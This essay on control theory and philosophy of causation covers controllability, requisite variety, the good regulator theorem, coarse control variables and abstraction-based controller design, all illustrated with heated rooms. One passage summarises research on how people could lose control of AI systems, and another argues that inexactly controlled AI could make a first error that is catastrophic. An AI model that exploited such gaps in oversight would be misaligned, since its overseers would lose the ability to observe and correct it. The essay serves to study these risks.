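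Liu and Barabási accept the derivation but question its assumption that each node's own dynamics can have any strength independently of the others'. If all nodes have identical dynamics, the rank in Kalman's test is the same as if they had none. The rooms leak heat at the same rate, so one furnace is not enough to control the house. But if the study loses heat 10% faster, so that x₂′ = −1.1x₂ + u, then AB becomes (−1, −1.1), which is linearly independent of B, so the house is controllable.

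No two real rooms leak at exactly the same rate, which seems to favour Cowan and colleagues. But a single input may still have to be connected at many points. Nepusz and Vicsek's *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) notes that when each node is paired with itself, the one signal goes to every node in the network. More importantly, an answer that changes from no to yes because of a 0.001% difference in insulation is little help to someone who wants to know what they can do with an ordinary furnace.

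### The cost of getting there

Suppose both rooms of the unequal house are at 20 degrees, it is 0 degrees outside, and the person at the dial wants the study at 21 and the kitchen at 19 in six hours. Kalman's test shows that this is possible. The effects of cooling fade faster in the leakier study, so the person has to cool both rooms hard and then heat them hard. If each phase lasts three hours, u must be about −260 and then about 188, which puts both rooms close to 90 degrees below zero halfway through.

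All this changes the temperature of each room by one degree, and the change does not last, because at any constant setting the kitchen settles 10% further above the outdoor temperature than the study does. Controllability in Kalman's sense requires only that a controller can bring the system to a state, even if it cannot keep it there.

Control theorists measure the effort of control as "control energy", the square of the input added up over time, which may or may not correspond to physical energy. According to Liu and Barabási, if a controller drives only one node of a network with N nodes, the energy needed to move the network in the most difficult direction grows like e^N. Going from 10 nodes to 20 therefore multiplies the energy by about 22,000. If the controller drives N_D nodes, the energy grows like e^(N/N_D), so driving a fixed share of the nodes stops this exponential growth. Taking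 longer also reduces the energy, but only up to a point.

Computation is another obstacle. Liu and Barabási report Sun and Motter's finding that numerical calculations of a suitable input always fail below a certain number of inputs, even for networks that pass Kalman's test. Sun and Motter also showed that when there are fewer inputs than state variables, the route between two very similar states that uses the least energy usually takes a long detour, much like the trip to 90 below zero.

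Reynolds's *Coarse graining and control theory model reduction* therefore treats controllability as a matter of degree as well as a yes-or-no question. It measures the degree with a matrix called the controllability gramian, which shows how far an input of fixed energy can move the state in each direction. In the unequal house, the furnace can easily change the average temperature but can barely change the difference between the rooms. Because a real furnace has limited power, this house is in practice much more like the one with identical rooms than Kalman's test suggests.

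### Seeing what the machine is doing

A controller who relies on feedback also has to find out what state the machine is in. Reynolds calls a system observable if someone can work out its starting state completely by measuring its outputs for a while. The test mirrors Kalman's. The system is observable if the matrix formed by stacking the rows of C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

A thermometer that shows only the average of the two identical rooms fails this test because the difference between the rooms never affects the reading. A thermometer in the kitchen also fails while the door between the rooms is shut. But if the door is open, a warm study slows the cooling of the kitchen, so someone who knows the furnace setting and how quickly heat passes through the door can work out the temperature of the study from the kitchen thermometer alone. The open door does not help her control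 the difference, though. The furnace still heats both rooms equally, so even if she knows that the study is too cold, she can only wait.

Observability comes in degrees too. In Reynolds's example, an instrument can track one particle in a bath of many others but cannot reconstruct the motion of the rest. Instruments cannot reconstruct the motion of the molecules in a heated room either. But controlling an output often requires observing little more than that output. A thermostat, for example, works with a single temperature reading.

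### Having enough responses

Kalman's equation allows the input to take any value, but many controllers have only a few responses to choose from. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes such cases as a game. A disturbance sets the row of a table, the regulator detects the row and selects a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. The regulator's goal is to keep the outcomes within an acceptable set.

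Ashby's law of requisite variety applies if, for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so c responses can bring at most c disturbances to the same outcome. With r disturbances, at least r/c different outcomes must therefore remain.

So with 64 disturbances and 8 responses, at least 8 outcomes remain. Suppose the temperature outdoors can take 64 values, half a degree apart, from −12 to 19.5 degrees. A heater has 8 settings, which warm the house by 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 28 degrees. A person using it can always bring the house to one of the 8 half-degree values from 16 to 19.5. A tenant who is happy with any of these can be comfortable every day. A tenant who accepts only the 4 values from 18 to 19.5 would need a heater with at least 16 settings.

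But the law gives only a minimum, and having enough responses does not guarantee good ones. If the 8 settings warmed the house by 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 3.5 degrees, they could still reduce the number of outcomes to 8, but those outcomes would be −8.5, −4.5, −0.5 and so on up to 19.5 degrees. The law applies only to the number of outcomes, not to how far apart they are or whether anyone could live with them.

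The condition about columns also matters, because a machine may absorb some disturbances without any response. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page of the Principia Cybernetica project, calls this buffering and subtracts both it and the regulator's variety from the variety of the disturbances. If insulation makes each pair of neighbouring outdoor temperatures produce the same indoor temperature, the minimum falls from 8 outcomes to 4. In bits, the disturbances contribute 6, and subtracting 3 for the responses and 1 for the insulation leaves 2.

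Buffering is one reason a dial with 32 settings can be enough for a room with about 10²⁷ molecules of air, since nobody has to respond to differences in the molecules' arrangement that leave the temperature the same. Cameron (1998), in *The Naturalisation of Intentionality and Rationality Using Systems*, defines variety as the number of environmental states a regulator has to distinguish, which excludes those differences.

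Poor sensing limits a regulator just as having too few responses does. If the person with the 8-setting heater can tell only whether the day is warm or cold, she can choose only one setting for each, and at least 32 outcomes remain. In Ashby's terms, a regulator cannot remove more variety than it can carry as a channel of communication. In one of his exercises, a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which is about 6.3 bits per second. Because these controls are normally sufficient, he asks the reader to use that rate to estimate how much disturbance gusts, traffic and shoals can cause.

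Ashby also explains why a thermostat can never be perfect. It responds to a disturbance, such as someone opening a door, only once the temperature has begun to change. The better it holds the temperature steady, the less information it gets about what is disturbing the room. It therefore has to allow small errors to prevent large ones, just as the simple cruise control needed a small gap in speed to keep the throttle open.

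The law seems to set a strict limit on one person's control of something very large. Ashby claimed that Hitler's control over Germany, which people called total, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". That is fair as a claim about what one man could respond to personally. But subordinates who carry out a ruler's aims add responses of their own, and a ruler who cares about only a few coarse facts may not need to respond to most of what happens. Ashby himself describes how a regulator can extend someone else's control. If the regulator can hold any chosen outcome against every disturbance, whoever chooses the outcome has complete control over it. A good thermostat gives nearly this much control over a room's temperature to the person who sets it.

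### Does a controller need a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. The theorem concerns a system that is in one of several states, each with a known probability. A regulator responds to the state, perhaps partly at random, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. The best regulator is the one that makes the outcome most predictable, as measured by the outcome's entropy. People often quote the title as proof that anyone who controls a thing must understand it, but the theorem is narrower than that.

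Suppose a regulator sometimes produces outcome a and sometimes outcome b when the system is in a given state. Always producing whichever of the two is already more common would make the outcomes more predictable overall. So the best regulator produces only one outcome in each state. It might still switch between responses that lead to that outcome, but this would be needlessly complicated. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has exactly one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call this assignment of responses to states a model.

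That is much less than most people mean by a model. For the heater with 8 settings, it is a list that assigns a setting to each of 64 outdoor temperatures. The list contains no predictions and nothing about walls or insulation. If the same setting were best every day, a heater stuck at that setting would count as a model of the weather. The theorem also assumes that the regulator responds to the state directly, so it never has to infer the state from incomplete evidence, which is one of the main uses of a model.

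John Wentworth made similar criticisms in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and proved a stronger version. In his version, the regulator gets only indirect evidence about the system and must choose what to remember before it learns which of many tasks it will face. If the tasks are varied enough, the smallest memory that still allows the best choices holds the probability of each state of the system given the evidence. Those probabilities are much closer to a model in the ordinary sense. But the result applies to controllers that must prepare for many tasks with little memory, so it doesn't cover a thermostat, which has only one task.

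Another engineering result supports part of the slogan. In the 1970s Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham showed that a linear controller that completely removes the effect of a lasting disturbance, even when the machine differs slightly from its description, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For a car on a steady slope, that copy can be as simple as a running total of past speed errors, because the slope is constant and the total also stays constant when the error is zero. The controller still needs no model of the engine, the road or the driver.

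### Four conditions from safety engineering

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, draws on Ashby to list four conditions for controlling a process. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the state of the process, be or contain a model of the process, and be able to find out what state the process is in. Leveson treats many accidents as failures of control rather than of a component, and an investigator can use the list to check which conditions were not met.

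The worker in the nitroglycerin factory had a thermometer, a way to cool the batch and a goal. He cooled the thermometer instead of the batch, so he lacked a model that connected the reading to the batch. One could equally blame the goal, because his instructions were about the reading. The list helps to locate a failure, but it is not always enough to determine which condition failed.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply Leveson's approach to AI. They look for causes of lost control in how the controller chooses actions, in its model of the process, in the process itself, and in the sensors, the actuators (the devices that carry out its actions) and the delays between them. An AI system can be the controller or what people are trying to control. They stress that people may lose control of the whole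 even if every AI system involved operates exactly as its developers trained it to.

This way of looking for causes covers more than some official definitions of loss of control. Barrett and colleagues quote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. These are all ways of acting on the model, so an operator who could do all three but could not tell when to do them would satisfy the code's wording without meeting Leveson's condition about observation. Barrett and colleagues limit their analysis to a simple arrangement, leaving out groups of AI agents and systems that modify their own training. They also leave open whether the analysis would work for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general.

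Leveson's conditions, read literally, are also not sufficient. Suppose the person with two identical rooms wants the study to be warmer than the kitchen. She has a goal, a furnace that affects both rooms, an exact model of the house and a thermometer in each room. She still cannot do it, because the furnace does not affect the difference between the rooms. The condition about action has to mean that the controller can change the part of the state that the goal is about, in the direction the goal requires and with the resources available.

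## Can control exist at a coarse level and be absent at a fine one?

A goal is often about a coarse part of the state. The person at the dial wants the room at 20 degrees, whatever the individual molecules are doing. But saying that she controls the temperature and not the molecules can sound contradictory, like saying someone moved a crowd without moving anybody in it.

The philosopher John Campbell argued in 2010 that psychological variables, such as what a person intends to do, are "control variables" for the outcomes people care about in human action. A person has an intention by being in one of many possible physical states of the brain and body, but Campbell says there are no control variables for the same outcomes at the physical level. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses this argument to ask when an AI system controls its own actions. The same variables would matter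 to anyone trying to control the system from outside.

List borrows a definition from the philosopher Adina Roskies, who counts something as a control variable if changing it alone systematically changes whatever else one cares about. Bassi (2013), in *Interventionism and the Exclusion Problem*, describes Campbell's example of a radio. Turning a dial changes the output in an orderly way. Interfering with the circuits also changes the output, and can destroy the radio, but no orderly relation connects the physical states of the circuitry to the sound. Campbell says he is looking for the "control panel" of a system. *campbell's causal control criteria* (2009), a blog post recalling a talk he gave in Oxford, adds that a control variable has no needless redundancy, that more of the cause gives more of the effect, and that the variable's value is easy to work out.

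An engineer could object that a volume knob works by changing one electrical resistance, and that the sound depends quite systematically on that resistance. This seems right. Campbell's point holds for a complete physical description of the circuits, but not for every physical quantity in that description.

### The dial and one arrangement of its molecules

In 2009, List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, gave a more exact test. One property makes a difference to another if two things are true:

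1. In every relevantly similar situation where the first is present, the second is present.
2. In every relevantly similar situation where the first is absent, the second is absent.

Suppose the dial is at 20 on a cold evening and the room reaches 20 degrees. The room would also reach 20 on other such evenings with the dial at 20. If the dial were at 19 or 21, the room would reach that temperature instead. Both conditions hold, so the setting makes a difference to the room's temperature.

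The exact arrangement of the molecules in the dial fixes the dial's position. Whenever the molecules are in this arrangement, the dial is at 20 and the furnace heats the room accordingly, so the first condition holds. The second condition fails, because if the arrangement had been different, the smallest difference would have been one molecule slightly further left, with the dial still at 20 and the room just as warm. So the exact arrangement makes no difference to the temperature, even though the setting it realises does.

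Roskies's definition leads to the same answer. Turning the dial through its 21 settings in order takes the room through 21 temperatures in order. But if someone went through the dial's molecular arrangements one by one, a huge number would leave the room's temperature unchanged, some would change it by a degree, and in some the dial would be broken.

Stephen Yablo calls a cause "proportional" when it is just specific enough for its effect. List and Menzies illustrate the idea with a drug that cures patients at any regular dose of 150 mg or more and at no lower dose. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. "Exactly 150 mg" is too specific, because 200 mg would also have worked, and "more than 50 mg" is too general, because 100 mg would not have worked.

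The test gives a slightly odd result for the mild day, when the room would have been at 20 with the heating off. Any setting from 10 to 20 would have left it at 20, so "the dial is at 20" fails the second condition. The fact that the dial was not above 20 made the difference. This does not take away the person's control, because control depends on what would happen across a range of choices, not only on what made the difference on one occasion.

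Campbell's denial that there are physical control variables is harder to defend in light of an experiment that List and Menzies discuss. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes planned reaches. From the firing rates, a program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing can produce the same rate, so no exact sequence makes the difference to where the monkey reaches. But an average firing rate is also a physical quantity, and it is a plausible control variable, although recording it does not prove that changing it would move the arm. So Campbell's claim looks too strong unless "the physical level" means only the most detailed physical description. The narrower claim, that there are no control variables at that most detailed level,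 is enough for the heated room example, because temperatures and dial settings are themselves physical.

### Do the molecules do all the work?

Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument is the best-known reason for denying that coarse properties cause anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls it the leading objection to the view that behaviour has both a sufficient physical cause and a distinct mental one. The argument depends on the principle, in List and Menzies's wording, that if a property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect. One property supervenes on another if the first cannot change without a change in the second, as a dial's position cannot change unless its molecules move.

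Given the furnace and the walls as they are, the exact arrangement of the dial's molecules is sufficient for the room to reach 20 degrees. The dial's position supervenes on that arrangement, so by Kim's principle the position causes nothing. One might conclude that the person has no control over the temperature, because she cannot choose the exact arrangement that causes it.

List and Menzies reply that something can be sufficient for an effect without causing it. If a man takes a contraceptive pill, that is sufficient for him not to get pregnant, but the pill makes no difference, since he would not have got pregnant anyway. Kim answers that by causation he means the actual production of an effect, which he thinks is a stronger relation than dependence. List and Menzies object that nobody has properly explained production, and that one obvious explanation, on which a cause guarantees its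 effect under a wide range of conditions, would again count the man's pill as a cause.

The complaint is fair but not decisive, since people understand pushing and cutting well enough without a definition. A better reply, in the case of control, is that even if Kim is right and only molecules produce anything, the person at the dial still gets 20 degrees by choosing 20 and 22 by choosing 22. Her control is this dependence of the temperature on her choice, which the exclusion principle does not rule out.

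Bassi describes a more technical version of the problem, due to Michael Baumgartner. To find out whether one thing causes another, an experimenter should change the first while holding fixed anything else that might affect the second. But nobody can turn a dial while holding its molecules still, so no such experiment could show that the dial's position causes anything. James Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, answers that we should not require the molecules to be held fixed, because a change to the coarse variable is also a change to whatever realises it.

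Moving a crowd means moving the people in it, and heating a room means speeding up its molecules. The person who turns the dial affects the molecules a great deal, but she can't choose among the arrangements of them that have the same temperature.

List and Menzies reverse the exclusion argument. They call a coarse cause "realisation-insensitive" if small changes in how it is realised leave the effect in place. The fine property underneath such a cause fails the second condition and makes no difference to the effect, so the coarse cause excludes the fine one.

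A fine description can also contain a difference-maker when the coarse one does not. In roulette, whether the croupier spins the ball hard makes no difference to whether it lands on 17, because some hard spins end there and most don't. The speeds and positions of the ball and wheel make a difference only when they are specified very narrowly.

In some machines, both levels pass the test. A furnace dial might have a worn contact that works at only one exact angle within the mark for 20, and a notch that reliably holds the dial at that angle. Being at 20 makes a difference, and so does being at that exact angle, since any slight shift would leave the furnace off. List and Menzies prove that coarse and fine causes can coexist in this way only if the coarse one is sensitive to how it is realised. Which levels pass depends on how the machine works, so Kim's principle cannot settle this in advance.

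### Why simpler descriptions exist

The physicist Howard Pattee argued in 1968, in *Physical Conditions for Primitive Functional Hierarchies*, that control requires a second, simpler description of the same matter. He was working on the origin of life and wanted to explain how a collection of molecules could come to control its own members. In classical physics, the exact state of the molecules and the laws of motion already determine everything the molecules will do, which seems to leave no room for a further rule.

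In *Physical Problems of Decision-Making Constraints*, Pattee (1973) explains why describing a decision takes more than one level. Making a decision means using a rule to reduce the number of alternatives. The alternatives have to be possible, or there would be nothing to decide, but once the rule takes effect, some become impossible or at least improbable. Nothing can be both possible and impossible under the same laws, so the alternatives and the rule must belong to different levels. The exact state leaves no alternatives open, so they appear only in a description that omits some detail.

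List makes the related point that what is possible depends on the level of description. If the furnace is off and a record in whole degrees gives the room's temperature as 19, the next entry might be 19 or 18, depending on decimals that the record leaves out. Both entries are possible given the record, but only one is possible given the exact state of the house.

Pattee's main example is an enzyme, a large folded molecule that speeds up a particular chemical reaction. Its many atoms move in very complicated ways, as happens in any system with so many moving parts. Pattee found it remarkable that all this motion has a simple result, the faster formation of one kind of bond. Physicists can easily explain how a small change to one variable leads to complicated changes in a great many particles, but it is much harder to explain how such changes can repeatedly lead to a simple change in one variable.

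A cell contains no observer to describe it, so Pattee concluded that the simpler description must be physically present in the cell. An enzyme distinguishes molecules that fit it from those that don't, and the bond it forms is a record of the result. Pattee adds that a record gives control only if something else in the system responds to it.

He set man-made machines aside because their designers supply the simpler description, but a thermostat illustrates the idea well. In many old thermostats, a metal strip bends as the air warms, and the bend opens a switch. The strip sorts every possible arrangement of the air's molecules into "too cold" and "warm enough", and the furnace responds to the result. The strip responds only to the air's temperature, whether or not anyone is watching, though it may be a stretch to call a bent strip a description.

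Physicists cannot work out from the laws of motion alone which simplifications will be useful. They can calculate the pressure of a gas from the motion of its molecules once they have a definition of pressure, but they cannot get that definition from the equations. Pattee says the concept of pressure is useful only where something, such as a gauge, can measure it. There are also far too many possible simplifications to try them all. Three molecules can share three units of energy in only ten ways, but those ten can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways.

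Herbert Simon's 1962 idea of "near-decomposability" helps explain why some simplifications work. A system is nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. Simon's example was a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Suppose a temperature gap between two cubicles in the same room halves every ten minutes, a gap between two rooms halves every ten hours, and both start at 8 degrees. After two hours, the gap between the cubicles is about 0.002 degrees, while the gap between the rooms is still about 7. From then on, one temperature per room is nearly as informative as one per cubicle, so a controller can ignore the cubicles.

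In *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance* (2018), Woodward proposes a way to check such a shortcut. He says a few coarse variables can replace many fine ones if the fine ones are conditionally irrelevant, meaning that once someone has fixed the coarse variables, further changes to the fine ones make no difference to the outcome. If the kitchen is at 20 degrees, rearranging its molecules without changing the temperature doesn't affect whether the cook is comfortable. But if only the average temperature of the kitchen and the study is fixed at 20, moving heat between the rooms affects the cook's comfort a great deal. The average is still enough to work out how fast the house loses heat, provided both rooms leak equally.

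Not everything is nearly decomposable. Pattee quotes Simon's suggestion that if important complex systems exist without this kind of structure, "they may to a considerable extent escape our observation and understanding". Coarse descriptions work for almost everything people control, but this could be partly because people have not managed to control the systems for which such descriptions fail.

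### The whirlpool

*Emergence and Control* (meanderingmoose, 2020), a post on the AI forum LessWrong, gives a more practical reason for thinking that the low-level workings matter. It argues that controlling an emergent thing takes more understanding than creating one. A property is emergent, in this sense, if an observer could not predict it from their ideas of the parts. Anyone can make a whirlpool by putting a rock in a river, but controlling how the whirlpool behaves is much harder, because its behavior depends in complicated ways on the rock's size and shape and on the speed and depth of the water.

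Programmers create image-recognition systems in much the same way, by training a network of simulated neurons on thousands of labelled pictures. According to meanderingmoose, they cannot directly edit the network to stop it from recognising one type of cat, because they do not know how it represents that type. Future AI systems would be even harder to control directly, because what they represent would keep changing as they learned.

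Creating something is different from controlling it, and AI developers regularly encounter that difference. But meanderingmoose also claims that partial control is as hard as total control. On this view, keeping the whirlpool 3 centimetres wide requires a model of its complete behaviour, because all its parts are interconnected.

Control can probably exist at a coarse level and be absent at a fine one. Suppose there is a gate upstream of a whirlpool, and opening it a little always makes the whirlpool a little wider. Someone with a ruler can open the gate when the whirlpool is too narrow and close it when the whirlpool is too wide. She needs to know which way the gate changes the width, roughly how much and how soon, but not why. Cruise control holds a car's speed on a hill in the same way. Interconnection does not prevent this kind of control. A thermostat can hold a kitchen at 20 degrees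 even if the kitchen and a study constantly affect each other through an open door.

The method would fail if opening the gate sometimes widened the whirlpool and sometimes narrowed it, or if the river changed faster than she could respond. The knowledge she needs is how the whirlpool's width depends on the gate. Without a gate, even a perfect understanding of the water's motion would not let her control the whirlpool.

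meanderingmoose accepts that indirect control is possible. Programmers can label all pictures of one type of cat as "not a cat" and train the network again, and societies control people through laws, rewards and punishments. The objection is that these methods are inexact. That is a weaker claim than that people cannot control what they do not understand. (Researchers have also since learned to find and change some of the representations inside neural networks.)

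Inexact control is sometimes not good enough. Feedback can correct an error only after it has begun, and only if someone can measure it. A whirlpool that reaches 4 centimetres does no harm, and the person at the gate can learn from it. But if a machine's first large error would be a disaster, there is no chance to learn from it, and understanding the machine's inner workings may be the only way to foresee it. The whirlpool argument is therefore much more convincing for such machines than for whirlpools.

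Controlling minds at the coarse level also has problems. List points out that giving people information and motives usually influences their behaviour more effectively than trying to act on their brains directly. But Eronen, in *Interventionism and the Challenge of Psychological Causation*, warns that psychological interventions tend to be "fat-handed", changing several things at once, and "soft", pushing a variable in some direction without fixing its value. Telling a colleague that a meeting has moved to noon changes when he expects it to start, but it may also annoy him, and he may forget. Eronen thinks that causal control in psychology is realistic only for groups, and that findings about groups do not show what causes what in an individual. The cigarette tax had the same limitation.

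### In the machine or in the question?

A coarse control variable could be a feature of the machine, or just something people find convenient for explaining things. Part of the evidence for the second view is Yablo's example of a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. Woodward says that the target's being red explains this better than its being scarlet, since any other shade of red would also have made the pigeon peck.

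Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, replies that this depends on which alternatives one considers. If the choice is between a scarlet target and a cyan one, the pigeon pecks only at the scarlet one, so the finer description matches the pecking perfectly. Similarly, if we compare the dial's exact molecular arrangement with one other exact arrangement, in which the dial is at 15, the room's temperature depends perfectly on which of the two is present.

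Franklin-Hall shows that the obvious remedy, requiring a cause to cover every way the effect could come about, goes too far. The pigeon might also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum, so the best cause would be "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation". By the same standard, the best cause of the room's temperature would be something like "the dial at 20, or a log fire, or a warm day", which is almost uninformative. Franklin-Hall concludes that the theory needs stricter rules about what can count as a variable.

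Her argument is about explanation. Control has a stricter requirement, because the controller must be able to set the input. The person can set the dial to 20 or 15, but cannot choose between two exact arrangements of its molecules or make the day warm. This requirement favours the coarse variable, regardless of which explanation is more satisfying. It also means that the answer depends on who the controller is, since someone with a tool for placing single molecules would have more to choose from.

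Bassi thinks that control variables also depend on the goals of whoever is asking. Suppose the patient who took 150 mg recovered in five days. One doctor wants to know why the patient recovered at all, and the answer is a dose of at least 150 mg. Another wants to know why it took exactly five days, and the answer may be a dose of exactly 150 mg. Bassi argues that if causes must be proportional to their effects, then what causes what depends partly on our interests, which is hard to believe. People at Campbell's talk had a similar worry. *campbell's causal control criteria* replies on Campbell's behalf that the concept of a cause gets its meaning from the explanations people give, so the critics, rather than Campbell, have stretched it.

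Bassi prefers Woodward's less demanding account of causation, on which one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. On this account, the dial's setting and its molecular arrangement are both causes, and proportionality only separates better explanations from worse ones. This may be the right view of causation, but it is too weak for control, because hitting a radio with a hammer can change its volume without making the hammer a volume control.

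The two doctors are asking about different outcomes, so they do not disagree either. Once a doctor has specified an outcome, the way the drug acts on the body determines which doses make a difference to it, and asking about a different outcome would not make 100 mg cure the patient.

A control variable is defined relative to an outcome, which people choose, and a set of inputs, which depends on what the controller can do. The machine determines whether the outcome varies systematically with those inputs. For example, gamblers care where a roulette ball lands, but their interest doesn't give them a way to control it.

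## When does control of a simplified model carry over to the real machine?

Most controller designers work with a simplified model of the machine, which engineers call an abstraction. Someone planning when to run the furnace in the two-room house works with two temperatures and ignores the molecules. A plan that works in the model may still fail in the house, so it matters how the model relates to the house.

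The connection is simplest when the coarse description has dynamics of its own, meaning that anyone who knows the coarse state now can work out the next one without looking at the details. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, gives the condition for this. Let T be the rule that takes each fine state to the next one, and let M be the map from fine states to coarse ones. One can step a fine state forward and then simplify the result, or simplify first and then step the coarse state forward by some coarse rule T′. The coarse description has its own dynamics if some T′ makes the two routes agree for every fine state x:

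M(T(x)) = T′(M(x)).

Mathematicians then say that simplifying and stepping forward commute, and Butterfield says that the two levels "mesh". The levels fail to mesh if two fine states correspond to the same coarse state but move to different coarse states.

The average temperature of two identical rooms meets the condition. With the furnace off, it falls at a rate that depends only on the average itself. This is no longer true if the study leaks heat 10% faster than the kitchen. When both rooms are 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature, the average then falls at a rate of 21 degrees per unit of time. When the kitchen is 10 degrees above the outdoor temperature and the study is 30 above, the average is the same but falls at a rate of 21.5.

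Physicists have found some very useful descriptions that mesh, including the equations for diffusion and fluid flow. Butterfield adds that in such cases the agreement may eventually fail, may have a small class of exceptions, and may be exact only for infinitely many particles.

When two levels do not mesh, one can try to change the coarse states until they do. If a room cools by exactly 0.3 degrees every ten minutes and a display rounds its temperature down to a whole degree, a reading of 19 may be followed by 19 or 18, depending on whether the room is below 19.3. Treating 18 and 19 as one reading removes this ambiguity, but then 17 has to be merged too, and then 16, until the display is useless. Splitting 19 into two readings at 19.3 works better, but one split is not enough, because a room between 19.3 and 20 moves to between 19 and 19.7, which is on both sides of the new boundary. After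 nine rounds of splitting, the display reads in tenths of a degree. If the room cooled by an amount whose decimals never repeated, the splitting would never end.

Butterfield stresses that a failure to mesh need not be a problem. In the pilot-wave version of quantum mechanics, for example, the exact positions of the particles and the usual quantum state together determine everything that happens next. The quantum state alone omits the positions, so it changes partly at random, but with known probabilities. He is more concerned about Jerry Fodor's picture of higher-level sciences with their own laws, and agrees with David Papineau that Fodor assumed meshing without justifying it. Papineau argues that selection often secures meshing. This seems right for ordinary machines, since a manufacturer would not keep selling a furnace whose dial position did not predict its heat.

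### A model that does not promise too much

A controller can often work without a fully predictable model. If the next coarse state might be any of three, and the controller can handle all three, it does not need to know which one will occur.

*Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) describes how engineers use simplified models. They replace a machine that has infinitely many states with a model that has finitely many, and restate the goal in the model's terms. A computer then searches for a controller for the model, using the kind of algorithm that finds routes on a map. Finally, the engineers turn this controller into one for the machine.

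*Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Roy, Tabuada and Majumdar, 2010) treats the search for a controller as a game. The controller picks an input, and the environment picks the next state from those the input allows. A controller is good enough only if it achieves the goal whichever states the environment picks.

For the last step to work, the model must not promise the controller more than the machine delivers, and it must allow for everything the machine might do. Engineers make this precise with a condition called an alternating simulation relation. It starts from a relation R, a list of which real states x₁ match which model states x₂. Write U₁(x₁) for the inputs available on the machine in state x₁, and F₁(x₁, u₁) for the states it might move to under the input u₁. U₂ and F₂ are the same things for the model. The condition is

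∀(x₁, x₂) ∈ R, ∀u₂ ∈ U₂(x₂), ∃u₁ ∈ U₁(x₁), ∀x₁⁺ ∈ F₁(x₁, u₁), ∃x₂⁺ ∈ F₂(x₂, u₂) such that (x₁⁺, x₂⁺) ∈ R.

Whenever a real state matches a model state, each input available in that model state must have a corresponding machine input. Whatever state the machine moves to under its input, the model could have moved to a matching state under its own.

If this holds, then for every controller that works with the model, there is a controller for the machine that makes every run of the machine match a possible run of the model. The restated goal must also be strict enough that any real behaviour matching an acceptable behaviour of the model is itself acceptable.

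A model may be far too pessimistic about the machine, allowing for disturbances that never happen or leaving out useful inputs. Any controller that works with such a model still works on the machine. But if the computer finds no controller for the model, the machine may still be easy to control.

### Three cells and a heater

Suppose someone wants to keep a room between 17 and 23 degrees. In each step they either heat or cool the room by 1 to 2 degrees, but they cannot choose or predict the exact amount. Their thermometer shows only which of three 2-degree cells the temperature is in.

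| Cell | Possible temperatures after heating | Possible temperatures after cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Cold (17 to 19) | 18 to 21: cold or middle | 15 to 18: may leave the range |
| Middle (19 to 21) | 20 to 23: middle or warm | 17 to 20: cold or middle |
| Warm (21 to 23) | 22 to 25: may leave the range | 19 to 22: middle or warm |

The model has three states, one for each cell. It allows only heating in the cold cell, only cooling in the warm cell, and both in the middle cell. A controller that heats when the room is cold, cools when it is warm, and does either in between keeps the model in its three states forever. The same controller also keeps the real temperature between 17 and 23 forever, even though it has no access to the exact temperature.

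If heating adds 1.5 degrees, a room in the cold cell at 17.2 degrees stays there, while one at 18.5 moves to the middle cell. The starting cell alone doesn't determine the next one, so the simplified model lists both outcomes as possible, and both are acceptable.

With a single 6-degree cell, neither input is available in the model, because heating might take a room at 22 out of the range and cooling might do the same to a room at 18. Planning ahead does not help, even if the person knows the starting temperature exactly, because each step adds a degree of uncertainty. After seven steps the possible temperatures span 7 degrees, more than the whole range. The room is as controllable as before, and the person lacks only the information needed to control it.

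Two cells would have been enough to keep the room in range. If the thermometer shows only whether the room is above or below 20 degrees, heating below 20 and cooling above it holds the temperature between 18 and 22. No controller can guarantee a narrower range, however good its thermometer, because a 2-degree step in either direction from the middle of that range would overshoot, and the steps vary too much to be sure of avoiding the middle.

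More cells can make things worse. Suppose the thermometer can be wrong by half a degree. A reading of "middle" then means anything from 18.5 to 21.5. Heating from the top of that range could take the room to 23.5, and cooling from the bottom could take it to 16.5, so a controller that uses only the current reading has no safe choice. The two-cell thermometer still works with an error of a full degree. Control carries over when, for each reading, one action is safe at every temperature that could produce it. Two cells would also fail this test if the boundary were at 22 instead of 20.

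These guarantees depend on the accuracy of the figures of 1 and 2 degrees. The theorems connect a coarse mathematical description to a finer one, but someone still has to measure the room to check whether the finer one is true of it.

### Who needs to see the details?

The person with the three-cell thermometer presses the same button in the model and in the house. An alternating simulation relation requires only that some real input match each input in the model, and the choice of real input may depend on details the model leaves out.

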